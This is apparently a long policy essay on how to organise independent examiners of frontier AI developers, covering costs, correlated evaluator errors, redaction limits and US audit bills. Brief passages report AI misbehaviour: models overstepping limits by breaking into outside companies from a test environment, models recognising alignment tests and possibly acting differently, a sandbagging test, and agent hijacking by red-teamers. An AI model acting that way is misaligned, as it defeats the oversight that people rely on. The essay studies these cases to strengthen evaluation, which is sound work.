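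The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the single American overseer of audit firms, has had this problem. In 2015 KPMG hired one of the board's inspectors, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that KPMG had also received newer lists from a board employee who was looking for a job at the firm. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the case, which also covered cheating on its internal exams.

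### Publication

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, since the dangers of those models are much of the reason for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will still receive the full version.

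OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Anthropic's redactions were much heavier than those in METR's Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year. For that report, METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two projects asked different questions, but the more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence a developer will probably want to keep secret.

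A single examiner could make this worse. Anthropic worried about helping other developers, and an organisation with staff inside every developer would be the most obvious route for a leak. METR has already had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A single examiner could apply the same redaction rules to every developer and publish how much each had removed. A developer that withheld far more than the others would then face pressure to explain why. But only the examiner would have seen the withheld evidence, so the public would have to trust its interpretation.

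### The next invitation

Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that gives Transluce broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better terms for the second assessment. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this kind of pressure. Gyges makes a similar point about METR, whose staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice".

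METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026 it published a review of an Anthropic report that concluded the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

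However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May because of other evidence, and in November it again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. A developer can forgive criticism of its reasoning more easily than a public statement that its model is too dangerous to use. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't show whether an evaluator that made such a statement would be welcome back.

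A single examiner would have less reason to fear being replaced, but a developer could still decide to have no examiner at all. Only a legal right of entry would prevent that, and the examiner would then depend on whoever had granted the right.

### Dependence on a government

According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the most capable models undergo mandatory federal evaluations before release, but it did not want regulators to decide whether a model could be released. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, a government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. A government examiner with legal powers wouldn't need developers' goodwill to gain access, though it would have to please ministers, who have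 interests of their own.

American policy in mid-2026 shows how quickly those interests can change the rules. In May President Trump cancelled an order on voluntary model reviews on the day he was due to sign it. CIO Dive reports that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. In early June he signed the order that allows voluntary testing before release, though nothing about the models explains the reversal.

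A government that thinks it is in a race may not want to hear that its best company's model is unsafe, especially if its armed forces use that model. It may also want a harsh finding about a developer that has criticised it. If the examiner could hold up a release for a month, an investigation could be an expensive punishment even if it found nothing. A developer that can't influence the examiner may also be able to influence the minister who appoints the examiner's director. If a single body examines everyone, the developer needs to succeed only once.

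The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, appoints the accounting board's members and approves its budget. In 2021, after the presidency changed parties, the commission removed the board's chairman. In 2025, after the presidency changed parties again, the next chair left at the request of the commission's new head. There may have been good reasons for each change, but an examiner who expects to lose the job after the next election has less reason to resist the current government.

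Private evaluators can also become dependent on governments. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office in response to growing interest from the US government. The office is meant to work on policy questions, including procurement and national security. It could give Apollo a way to be heard when a developer ignores it, but it could also make Apollo more reluctant to criticise an administration it hopes to advise.

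A government can weaken an examiner without abolishing it, and high fixed costs make this easier. In the earlier example, a single body needs $50 million a year to examine six developers. If a government halves that to $25 million, the body can examine only one developer, because one costs $22.5 million and two cost $26 million. It could instead stop renewing its test library, which costs $15 million a year, and examine four developers for $21 million. Examining four would look better to outsiders, but the tests would be too easy for the newest models.

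Suppose instead that two governments each spend $30.5 million on a separate body that examines three developers. If one government halves its contribution, its body can't cover its fixed costs of $20 million and may have to close. The other body carries on, so at least three developers, instead of one, still have an examiner with up-to-date tests. Two bodies cost $11 million a year more than a single body, but neither government can end outside examination alone.

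## Where the comparison with utilities fails

Towns have one water company because a second set of pipes would be expensive and deliver the same water. Some of an AI examiner's work, such as running a fixed test or adding up compute, is like this. But an examiner's main product is a judgement about whether a developer's models and practices are safe, and a second examiner may notice if that judgement is wrong.

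### Comparing a power network with an examiner

| | Water or power network | AI examiner | Compute ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Litres or kilowatt-hours, the same from any supplier | A judgement that depends on who makes it and how | A number of operations, the same from any ledger with the same rules and records |
| What the customer wants | A good product | Often a favourable finding | Often a low number |
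| How people notice a failure | The lights go out or the taps run dry | Perhaps only when a model does harm | Records from developers and cloud companies don't match |
| What a second provider adds | Mostly cost | A chance of catching errors | Mostly cost |

A meter can measure how much electricity a household uses, and the electricity is the same whichever company generates it. If the power fails, people notice within seconds. But a finding that a model is safe can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, partly because models may recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well when it recognises a test and differently once people are using it. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead to it losing abilities or not being released, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that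 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model had recognised an alignment test, so the good result is hard to interpret.

A household suffers when its water is dirty, so it wants its supplier to provide clean water. A developer may prefer a lenient examiner, and most of the harm from a missed flaw could fall on other people.

Water quality isn't always easy to judge, either. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water source, and lead began to leach from old pipes. Officials insisted that the water was safe until researchers from Virginia Tech and a local doctor published their own results in 2015. Flint needed independent water testing even though it needed only one set of pipes.

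### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose an examiner misses 20% of serious flaws. If a second examiner also misses 20% and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In practice, a flaw that fools one examiner will often fool the other. For two examiners with the same miss rate p and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss a flaw is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

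A correlation of 0 means the two examiners' errors are independent, and 1 means they always miss the same flaws. At 0.5, both miss the same 12% of serious flaws (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12). Out of every 100 serious flaws, the first examiner misses 20 and the second catches 8 of those.

In the earlier example, one body spends $50 million a year examining six developers, so two bodies that each examine all six spend $100 million. If each developer has a 10% chance of a serious flaw each year, the six will average 0.6 serious flaws a year. The second examiner catches an extra 8% of these, which is 0.048 flaws a year, or about one every 21 years. The extra $50 million a year is therefore worth spending only if a missed flaw costs more than about $1.04 billion ($50 million / 0.048). If the bodies share the test library, which costs $15 million, the second examiner adds only $35 million a year,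 and the break-even figure falls to about $0.73 billion.

| Error correlation | Flaws that both miss | Break-even cost of a missed flaw, separate libraries | Break-even cost, shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $0.52 billion | $0.36 billion |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | $0.65 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 0.5 | 12% | $1.04 billion | $0.73 billion |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | $2.60 billion | $1.82 billion |

A serious failure could plausibly cost a billion dollars. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 probably cost large American companies around $5 billion, though it wasn't an attack. A flaw that helped someone build a biological weapon could cost far more. But many flaws that an examiner would call serious might do much less damage, and those alone would not justify paying for a second examiner.

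Dividing the developers between two bodies provides none of this benefit. Two bodies that share a library and each take three developers cost less than a single body. But every developer still has only one examiner, who misses 20% of serious flaws. Comparing the two bodies' findings wouldn't help much, because any difference might come from the developers.

Adding a second examiner also increases the number of false alarms. Suppose each examiner wrongly reports a serious flaw at 5% of the developers that don't have one, again with a correlation of 0.5. The second examiner then adds about 0.13 false alarms a year, or nearly three for every extra flaw it catches. If each false alarm delayed a release at a cost of $100 million, the break-even figure would rise from $1.04 billion to $1.31 billion.

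The calculation also assumes that developers fix every flaw an examiner reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Developers may have fixed some without saying so. But if they fix half of what examiners find, the second examiner prevents only 0.024 flaws a year. Persuading them to fix everything the first examiner reports would prevent 0.24, ten times as many, and would probably be a better use of the next $50 million.

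### How far evaluators agree

In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested the same model on the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it write. Singapore corrected its score to 96.2%, but it might never have found the error if it had been the only tester.

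They also disagreed on a reading test, but for a different reason. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model and had it reason step by step. All three scores were correct, but they measured slightly different things about what the model could do. A reader who saw only one wouldn't have known how much the instructions mattered.

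In a later exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), British, European and Australian officials ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time to see which choices mattered most. The set of tasks affected success much more than the settings did. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's tools made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit on the harder tasks barely helped one model, although it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures. But on AISI's own cyber ranges, a higher token limit had helped a lot. So an examiner that used only one kind of test could easily misjudge how much the limit matters.

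Evaluators sometimes agree even when they use different tests. AISI estimates how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double. Its estimate, which excludes Mythos, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. METR's figure for software tasks, a broader category, implies 4.2 months. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one set of tasks, but both organisations measure difficulty in much the same way and could share an error in method.

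A second opinion can also make a finding more precise. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" over earlier ones, while sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Epoch AI did this without special access to the model, so some second opinions cost little.

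Developers can be wrong about their own products too. In 2025 OpenAI's engineers thought some vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent were "useless" to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop. The more people look for such attacks, the more likely someone is to find one. CAISI analysed a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. The participants succeeded at least once against every model.

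### How closely errors are linked

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of, say, METR and AISI are, because measuring this would require a list of serious flaws that included the ones both had missed. Researchers can measure how correlated errors are among AI models that grade other models' work, because they can compare the grades with trusted answers. These measurements are relevant because examiners increasingly use such automated judges.

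Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. At that correlation, the second examiner in the example would pay for itself only if a missed flaw cost more than $1.18 billion.

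Hossain and colleagues also created ten more judges by prompting five smaller models in two ways each. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, but by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, two examiners whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent examiners.

Different kinds of judges can be more independent, and the correlation between a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07. But independence isn't enough to make a majority vote more accurate if the extra judges are poor. A vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A government looking for dangerous flaws might still want the mixed group, because it could investigate any alarm instead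 of taking a vote, but it would have to deal with more false alarms.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found linked errors, even between two kinds of automated judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models answer 568 forecasting questions about world events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Human examiners may therefore be more independent than AI judges, although those human forecasters probably had less in common than evaluators who share software and have often worked for the same companies.

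*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the smaller models, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. The reason models fail together makes little difference to whether a second examiner is worth paying for, because both examiners will probably miss a flaw that is hard for everyone to find.

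Asking the same examiner to repeat its work is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring 2,160 attempts at tasks such as helping an airline's customers. An AI judge gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but agreed with the test's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. At least one of them must often have been wrong about whether the agent had done its job, which the judge's consistency did not reveal.

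Disagreement can also reveal that the rules are unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI judges checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. One flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic and the others about 36%. Some disputes were about what the rules meant, such as whether leaving out relevant facts counts as untruthful. A single examiner would also have to settle such questions, but outsiders might not notice that it had made a choice.

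Correlated errors also make examiners too confident. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, taking a second sample and counting how many already have a mark. Two examiners could estimate the total number of flaws in the same way, by comparing their lists. Suppose there are 100 serious flaws and each examiner finds 80. If their errors are independent, about 64 flaws will be on both lists, and 80 × 80/64 gives the correct total of 100. With a correlation of 0.5, 72 flaws will be on both lists, and the formula gives 89. Since the examiners have found 88 between them, they would conclude that about one flaw remained, when there were 12.

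A government could measure miss rates more directly by planting flaws in some models without telling the examiners which ones. Developers would have to train flawed models and make sure not to release them, and examiners might guess which model was the real one. But without a check like this, any real examiner's miss rate will remain a guess, like the 20% in the example.

### Shared tools, shared blind spots

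Sharing tools saves money but can lead evaluators to make similar errors. Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, AISI's free software, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that converting tests into a partner's format had been painful. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and Manifund's *Inspect Evals* lists AISI, CAISI and METR among its users. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, as a common minimum. This may prevent evaluators from underestimating the models, but it means that part of every evaluator's set-up comes from the company it is evaluating.

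If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code for the school mathematics test, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

In the worked example, sharing the library saves $15 million, but it is worthwhile only if it doesn't raise the correlation between examiners' errors too much. If sharing raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65, the break-even cost of a missed flaw would be $1.04 billion, the same as with separate libraries. Above 0.65, the examiners would do better to build their own tests. Sharing the software that runs tests probably raises the correlation less than sharing the tests, because the software does not determine what an examiner looks for.

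For now, a second examiner may be fooled in the same way as the first. Transluce found that models were slightly more cautious when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

### Several evaluators for each developer

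In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It asks each developer to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them tell people where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which would get more work if developers agreed.

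The letter calls for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", and a developer could satisfy that by giving each evaluator a different subject. OpenAI's four assessors mostly divide the work this way. The two government institutes that worked with OpenAI in 2025 did the same, with CAISI concentrating on the security of agents and the UK institute on safeguards against biological misuse. Specialists may be better at their own subjects, but each question gets only one answer. Evaluators can report where they disagree only if at least two study the same subject.

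The argument against a monopoly evaluator is older than embedding. A few years ago, when METR was still a team within a research centre, some people in online discussions of AI safety doubted that everyone could agree on one evaluator and expected competition to produce better methods. Others feared that competing evaluators would become more and more lenient in a race to the bottom. Requiring two examiners for each developer would largely prevent this.

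Giving more people access makes leaks more likely, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that security worries already make developers reluctant to grant deep access. If each body has a 2% chance a year of a serious breach costing $1 billion, a second body with access to all six developers adds $20 million a year in expected losses. This raises the break-even figure for a missed flaw from $1.04 billion to $1.46 billion. The second body could reduce this risk by working on each developer's own computers, but the developer might then be able to watch the tests, and *Ensuring mutual privacy* argues that results are harder to trust when evaluators lack privacy.

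A shortage of experts could be a bigger problem. If the second body had to hire half of the first body's staff, both might do worse work. Suppose the miss rate of each rose from 20% to 30%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both would miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of serious flaws. One well-staffed body would miss 20%, so having two would cost far more for almost no benefit.

Many tests don't have a first outside opinion. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 of the documents that developers publish about their models and found that 68% were internal. Scarce experts may be more useful checking some of these first, with second opinions saved for the most dangerous cases. In the example, a second body that shared the library and examined only two developers would add $11 million a year. If those two had the most advanced models and each had a 20% yearly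 chance of a serious flaw, the second opinion would be worth its cost when a missed flaw cost more than $0.34 billion.

People can also exploit conflicting reports. A developer could advertise the milder one, and a rival or a hostile politician could quote the harsher one. The institutes that disagreed in 2024 resolved their disagreement by comparing logs, but they were testing a public model and nobody's release depended on the result. Examiners of an unreleased model would need permission to show each other their evidence. Someone would also have to decide in advance what happens while they disagree. Acting on the stricter finding is safer but makes each false alarm more harmful, while waiting for agreement loses much of the benefit of a second examination.

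### How quickly methods change

A water company can use the same pipes for decades, but AI examiners have to keep changing their methods. A single body might do this too slowly, because it would want to keep its scores comparable from year to year and because changing methods is expensive. When METR enlarged its task suite and switched to Inspect, for example, it had to test models again under the new set-up. A single body would also have no rival whose better results might pressure it to change, and laws might refer to its existing tests by name.

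The history of Inspect provides evidence both for and against a single shared body. METR and Apollo had each built their own framework, so they could compare Inspect with it when AISI released the tool. Apollo said some of Inspect's features would have taken months to build. A well-funded government body had made the best tool, which is an argument for size. But the decision to adopt it was better evidence of its quality because outsiders with alternatives had tried it first.

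A single body can update its tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. It has changed its tests repeatedly and says clearly that ratings from different periods aren't comparable. But cars change slowly, so a test that takes two years to revise is still useful. AI tests can become outdated much faster. OpenAI's GPT-6 models beat AISI's hardest cyber range the first time they were tested on it.

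New ideas for tests also still come from people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design evaluations in November 2026, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Researchers with unusual ideas need someone to fund them. If the head of a single body turns down half of all good ideas, the field loses half of them, whereas three bodies that each turn down half independently would all reject only one in eight. A single body could imitate this by giving several internal teams their own budgets, but its head could still shut down any of them.

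Results are hard to compare when examiners use different methods, and developers' own figures already have this problem. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Anthropic also changed the number of attempts it averaged scores over, from 5 to 25 and back to 5. The article recommends that outsiders run such tests in a standard way, ideally with separate organisations for subjects such as coding and biosecurity. That would give readers one comparable number per test without putting every subject under one organisation.

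### Where the comparison still holds

Once everyone follows the same method, some tests are almost like reading a meter. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with its results for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of the scores matched closely. Paying another examiner to run GPQA again would add very little.

The compute ledger is the best match for a utility. Two ledgers with complete records and the same counting rules should show the same total, just as two accurate electricity meters would. If they don't, someone has made a mistake, and the companies' records should help find it. A second ledger would therefore mostly duplicate the first rather than add an independent judgment.

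Unlike an ordinary utility customer, a developer may want the ledger to show a low number. But power companies have a similar problem with people who tamper with their meters, so they seal the meters and compare the power sent to a neighbourhood with the total on its bills. A ledger's operator could likewise compare a developer's reports with cloud companies' records of the machines the developer rented.

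The comparison is weaker when the ledger has to record what the chips were doing. A power company doesn't need to know whether a customer uses electricity for heating or baking, but a compute rule may count training and exclude safety tests. Deciding whether a run was really a safety test takes judgement, so a second opinion may be useful, but it doesn't require a second ledger. In the earlier example, with nine companies reporting, a full duplicate would cost $12 million a year, while having another organisation recheck a tenth of the companies' records would cost less than $1 million.

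## Sharing the costs without sharing the judgement

Until 1990, the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board ran almost all the power stations in England and Wales and the high-voltage lines between them. The lines were a natural monopoly, but the stations could easily have had different owners. When the government privatised the industry, it put the lines in one regulated company, National Grid, and divided the stations among competing generators. Large customers could choose their supplier from 1990, and every household could by 1999.

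Two Cambridge economists, David Newbery and Michael Pollitt, estimated in 1997 that the reform had permanently cut costs by the equivalent of about 5% a year, though shareholders kept most of the gain. Shareholders kept so much partly because the government had given all the coal and oil stations to two companies, which kept wholesale prices well above their costs for several years.

A network owner that also sells the competitive service can obstruct its competitors. The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 therefore separated the local telephone networks, which remained regional monopolies, from the long-distance business. In 1996 the US energy regulator took a milder approach with electricity. Companies could keep both their lines and their power stations, but they had to carry other generators' power on the same terms as their own.

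### Dividing an examiner's work

A government could split AI oversight in a similar way. One body could keep the compute ledger, maintain the test library, run a secure facility, hold the money and assign examiners to developers. Several other organisations could test the models, judge the evidence and publish their findings.

The shared tasks still give the central body some influence over the findings. Whoever chooses the tests in the library influences what every examiner looks for, so examiners should be free to add tests and keep some of their own. An assigner could send the most lenient examiner to a favoured developer. Assigning examiners by lottery would prevent this. A central body that also examined developers could use new tests for months before sharing them, just as a power company might favour its own stations. It should either stay out of examining or release every test to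 everyone at the same time.

In the earlier example, a single body examining six developers spends $50 million a year, and two bodies that share a test library and take three developers each spend $46 million in total. If running the fund and the lottery costs another $2 million, the total is $48 million, still less than the single body spends. If each examiner also rechecks one of the other's developers, two of the six developers get a second opinion and the total rises to $59 million, which is $9 million more than the single body spends.

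### How nine industries divide the work

Governments also have to decide which examinations to do themselves. Stein and colleagues based their answer on nine audit regimes, which they also used to estimate staff numbers. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and computer security at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's system for auditing large online platforms.

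They rated each industry on several features, using rough substitutes for those that are hard to measure, such as typical salaries for how rare an auditor's skills were and the number of Google News results for public concern. They also rated how much of the auditing public bodies did. Public bodies tended to do more where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to check, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft safety fit this description. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for a public body to test them all, so private organisations do most of that work.

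Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is, which depends mainly on the risks, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could develop them efficiently. If there are many audits and they don't require access to secret information, private auditors may be the better choice. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit those needs.

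For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies, or specialists those bodies appoint, carry out tests that look inside a model or could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors could check a developer's governance and security and run standard benchmarks, with a public body overseeing them.

Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing but did not measure how well it works. They assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit its risks. But governments might keep the auditing of the most dangerous industries to themselves out of habit or political caution, which would produce the same pattern. The history of these regimes may be more useful. In several of them, public bodies learned the work through years of access to information, wrote clearer guidelines and later let private auditors do more. A government examiner for AI could therefore be temporary.

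Stein and colleagues also point out that auditors want to be hired again, which encourages leniency when the audited company chooses the auditor, but gives them a reason to do good work when a public body chooses.

### Who pays, chooses and dismisses

The main American proposals give these powers to different people. Where a text doesn't name the payer, the table gives the most likely one.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who can dismiss it |
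|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | The fund |
| Licensed verifiers (House draft of June 2026) | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, or the government by revoking the licence |
| Yearly audits (Illinois law) | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act draft) | Taxpayers | The government | The government |

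*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each top AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. These companies were then investing $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate any that had worked with one company for too long.

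If two large developers paid $50 million each and four smaller ones paid $10 million each, such a fund would collect $140 million a year, almost three times what the single body in the example spends. But the two large developers would together pay $100 million, almost four times the $26 million it would cost them to hire their own examiner. If they left, the fund would lose 71% of its income, so a voluntary fund on these terms would depend on the goodwill of the companies with the most to gain by leaving.

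Koivula and Tlaie compare their plan to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The founders had a stronger reason than AI developers do to want honest inspections, because an explosion could destroy their own property.

The plan would also have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. Companies would have a say in how the fund was run and in who qualified as an assessor. If they could veto an assessor, they would together regain the choice of assessor that each had given up. A law could make the payments compulsory and limit the industry's influence, but it would also have to require developers to give assessors access, because the fund can't compel them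 to.

### Licensed verifiers

In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a market of licensed examiners, which their draft calls independent verification organisations (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. Each developer would have to retain a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

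CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would issue the licences. To get one, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests. Developers would then have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which OpenAI's four embedded assessors have no right to demand. Developers could impose narrow limits to protect secrets, but the verifier's report would have to describe any limit that mattered. The penalty for refusing access could reach $1 million a day.

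CAISI could withdraw a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete or models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. It could also order another audit to check the findings of an earlier one. The threat of a recheck should make verifiers more careful, particularly if CAISI ordered rechecks often.

The problem is that the developer would hire the verifier, and nothing in the draft's audit section stops it from replacing a strict one six months later. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it would leave them with less to lose from careless work.

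The scheme would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for four or five rounds of audits. A verifier that expected no further required audits would have much less future profit to protect by staying honest.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend this kind of market in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They point out that after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and Anthropic didn't notice for months. The public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield expect a market for verification to attract engineers and security researchers, and eventually insurers, who now have no trusted basis for pricing AI risks. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

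Their argument is a good one for having many examiners outside the developers, but it doesn't require developers to choose among them. CAISI could license the same verifiers, assign them by lottery and pay them from a levy on developers. The draft already has CAISI charge verifiers fees to cover the cost of licensing.

Anthropic privately pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still lose next year's contract over a harsh one.

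### What has become law

None of the federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July its sponsors turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

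Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte formally joining her. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Who would examine developers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
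| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Proposed in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, with government approval needed for release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside developers | Discussion draft |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditors, every year | Enacted |
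| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet, since it orders a study of licensing | Enacted |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its unfinished bills will have to start again in the next one. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could report that a developer had followed its own safety rules even if those rules were weak.

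The states have moved faster. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring together working groups on standards. The state's AB 1405 bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits, but a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor on the register.

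State laws could also multiply recurring audit costs. Suppose three states each required a separate audit of the same six developers. Even with a shared test library, three examiners in the earlier example would spend $120 million a year. If the states accepted each other's audits, two examiners could do the work for $46 million. States could still set their own rules about what a developer must do after an audit.

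A poorly designed audit law may achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too few cases to change employers' behaviour much.

Developers may not be able to wait for a better system. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The developers will presumably choose the auditors themselves, as OpenAI did in November.

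### A government examiner

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Three members of the House published an outline of the act in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the act a minimum that states could exceed. It is the only one of the three current federal proposals in which the government would do the testing itself.

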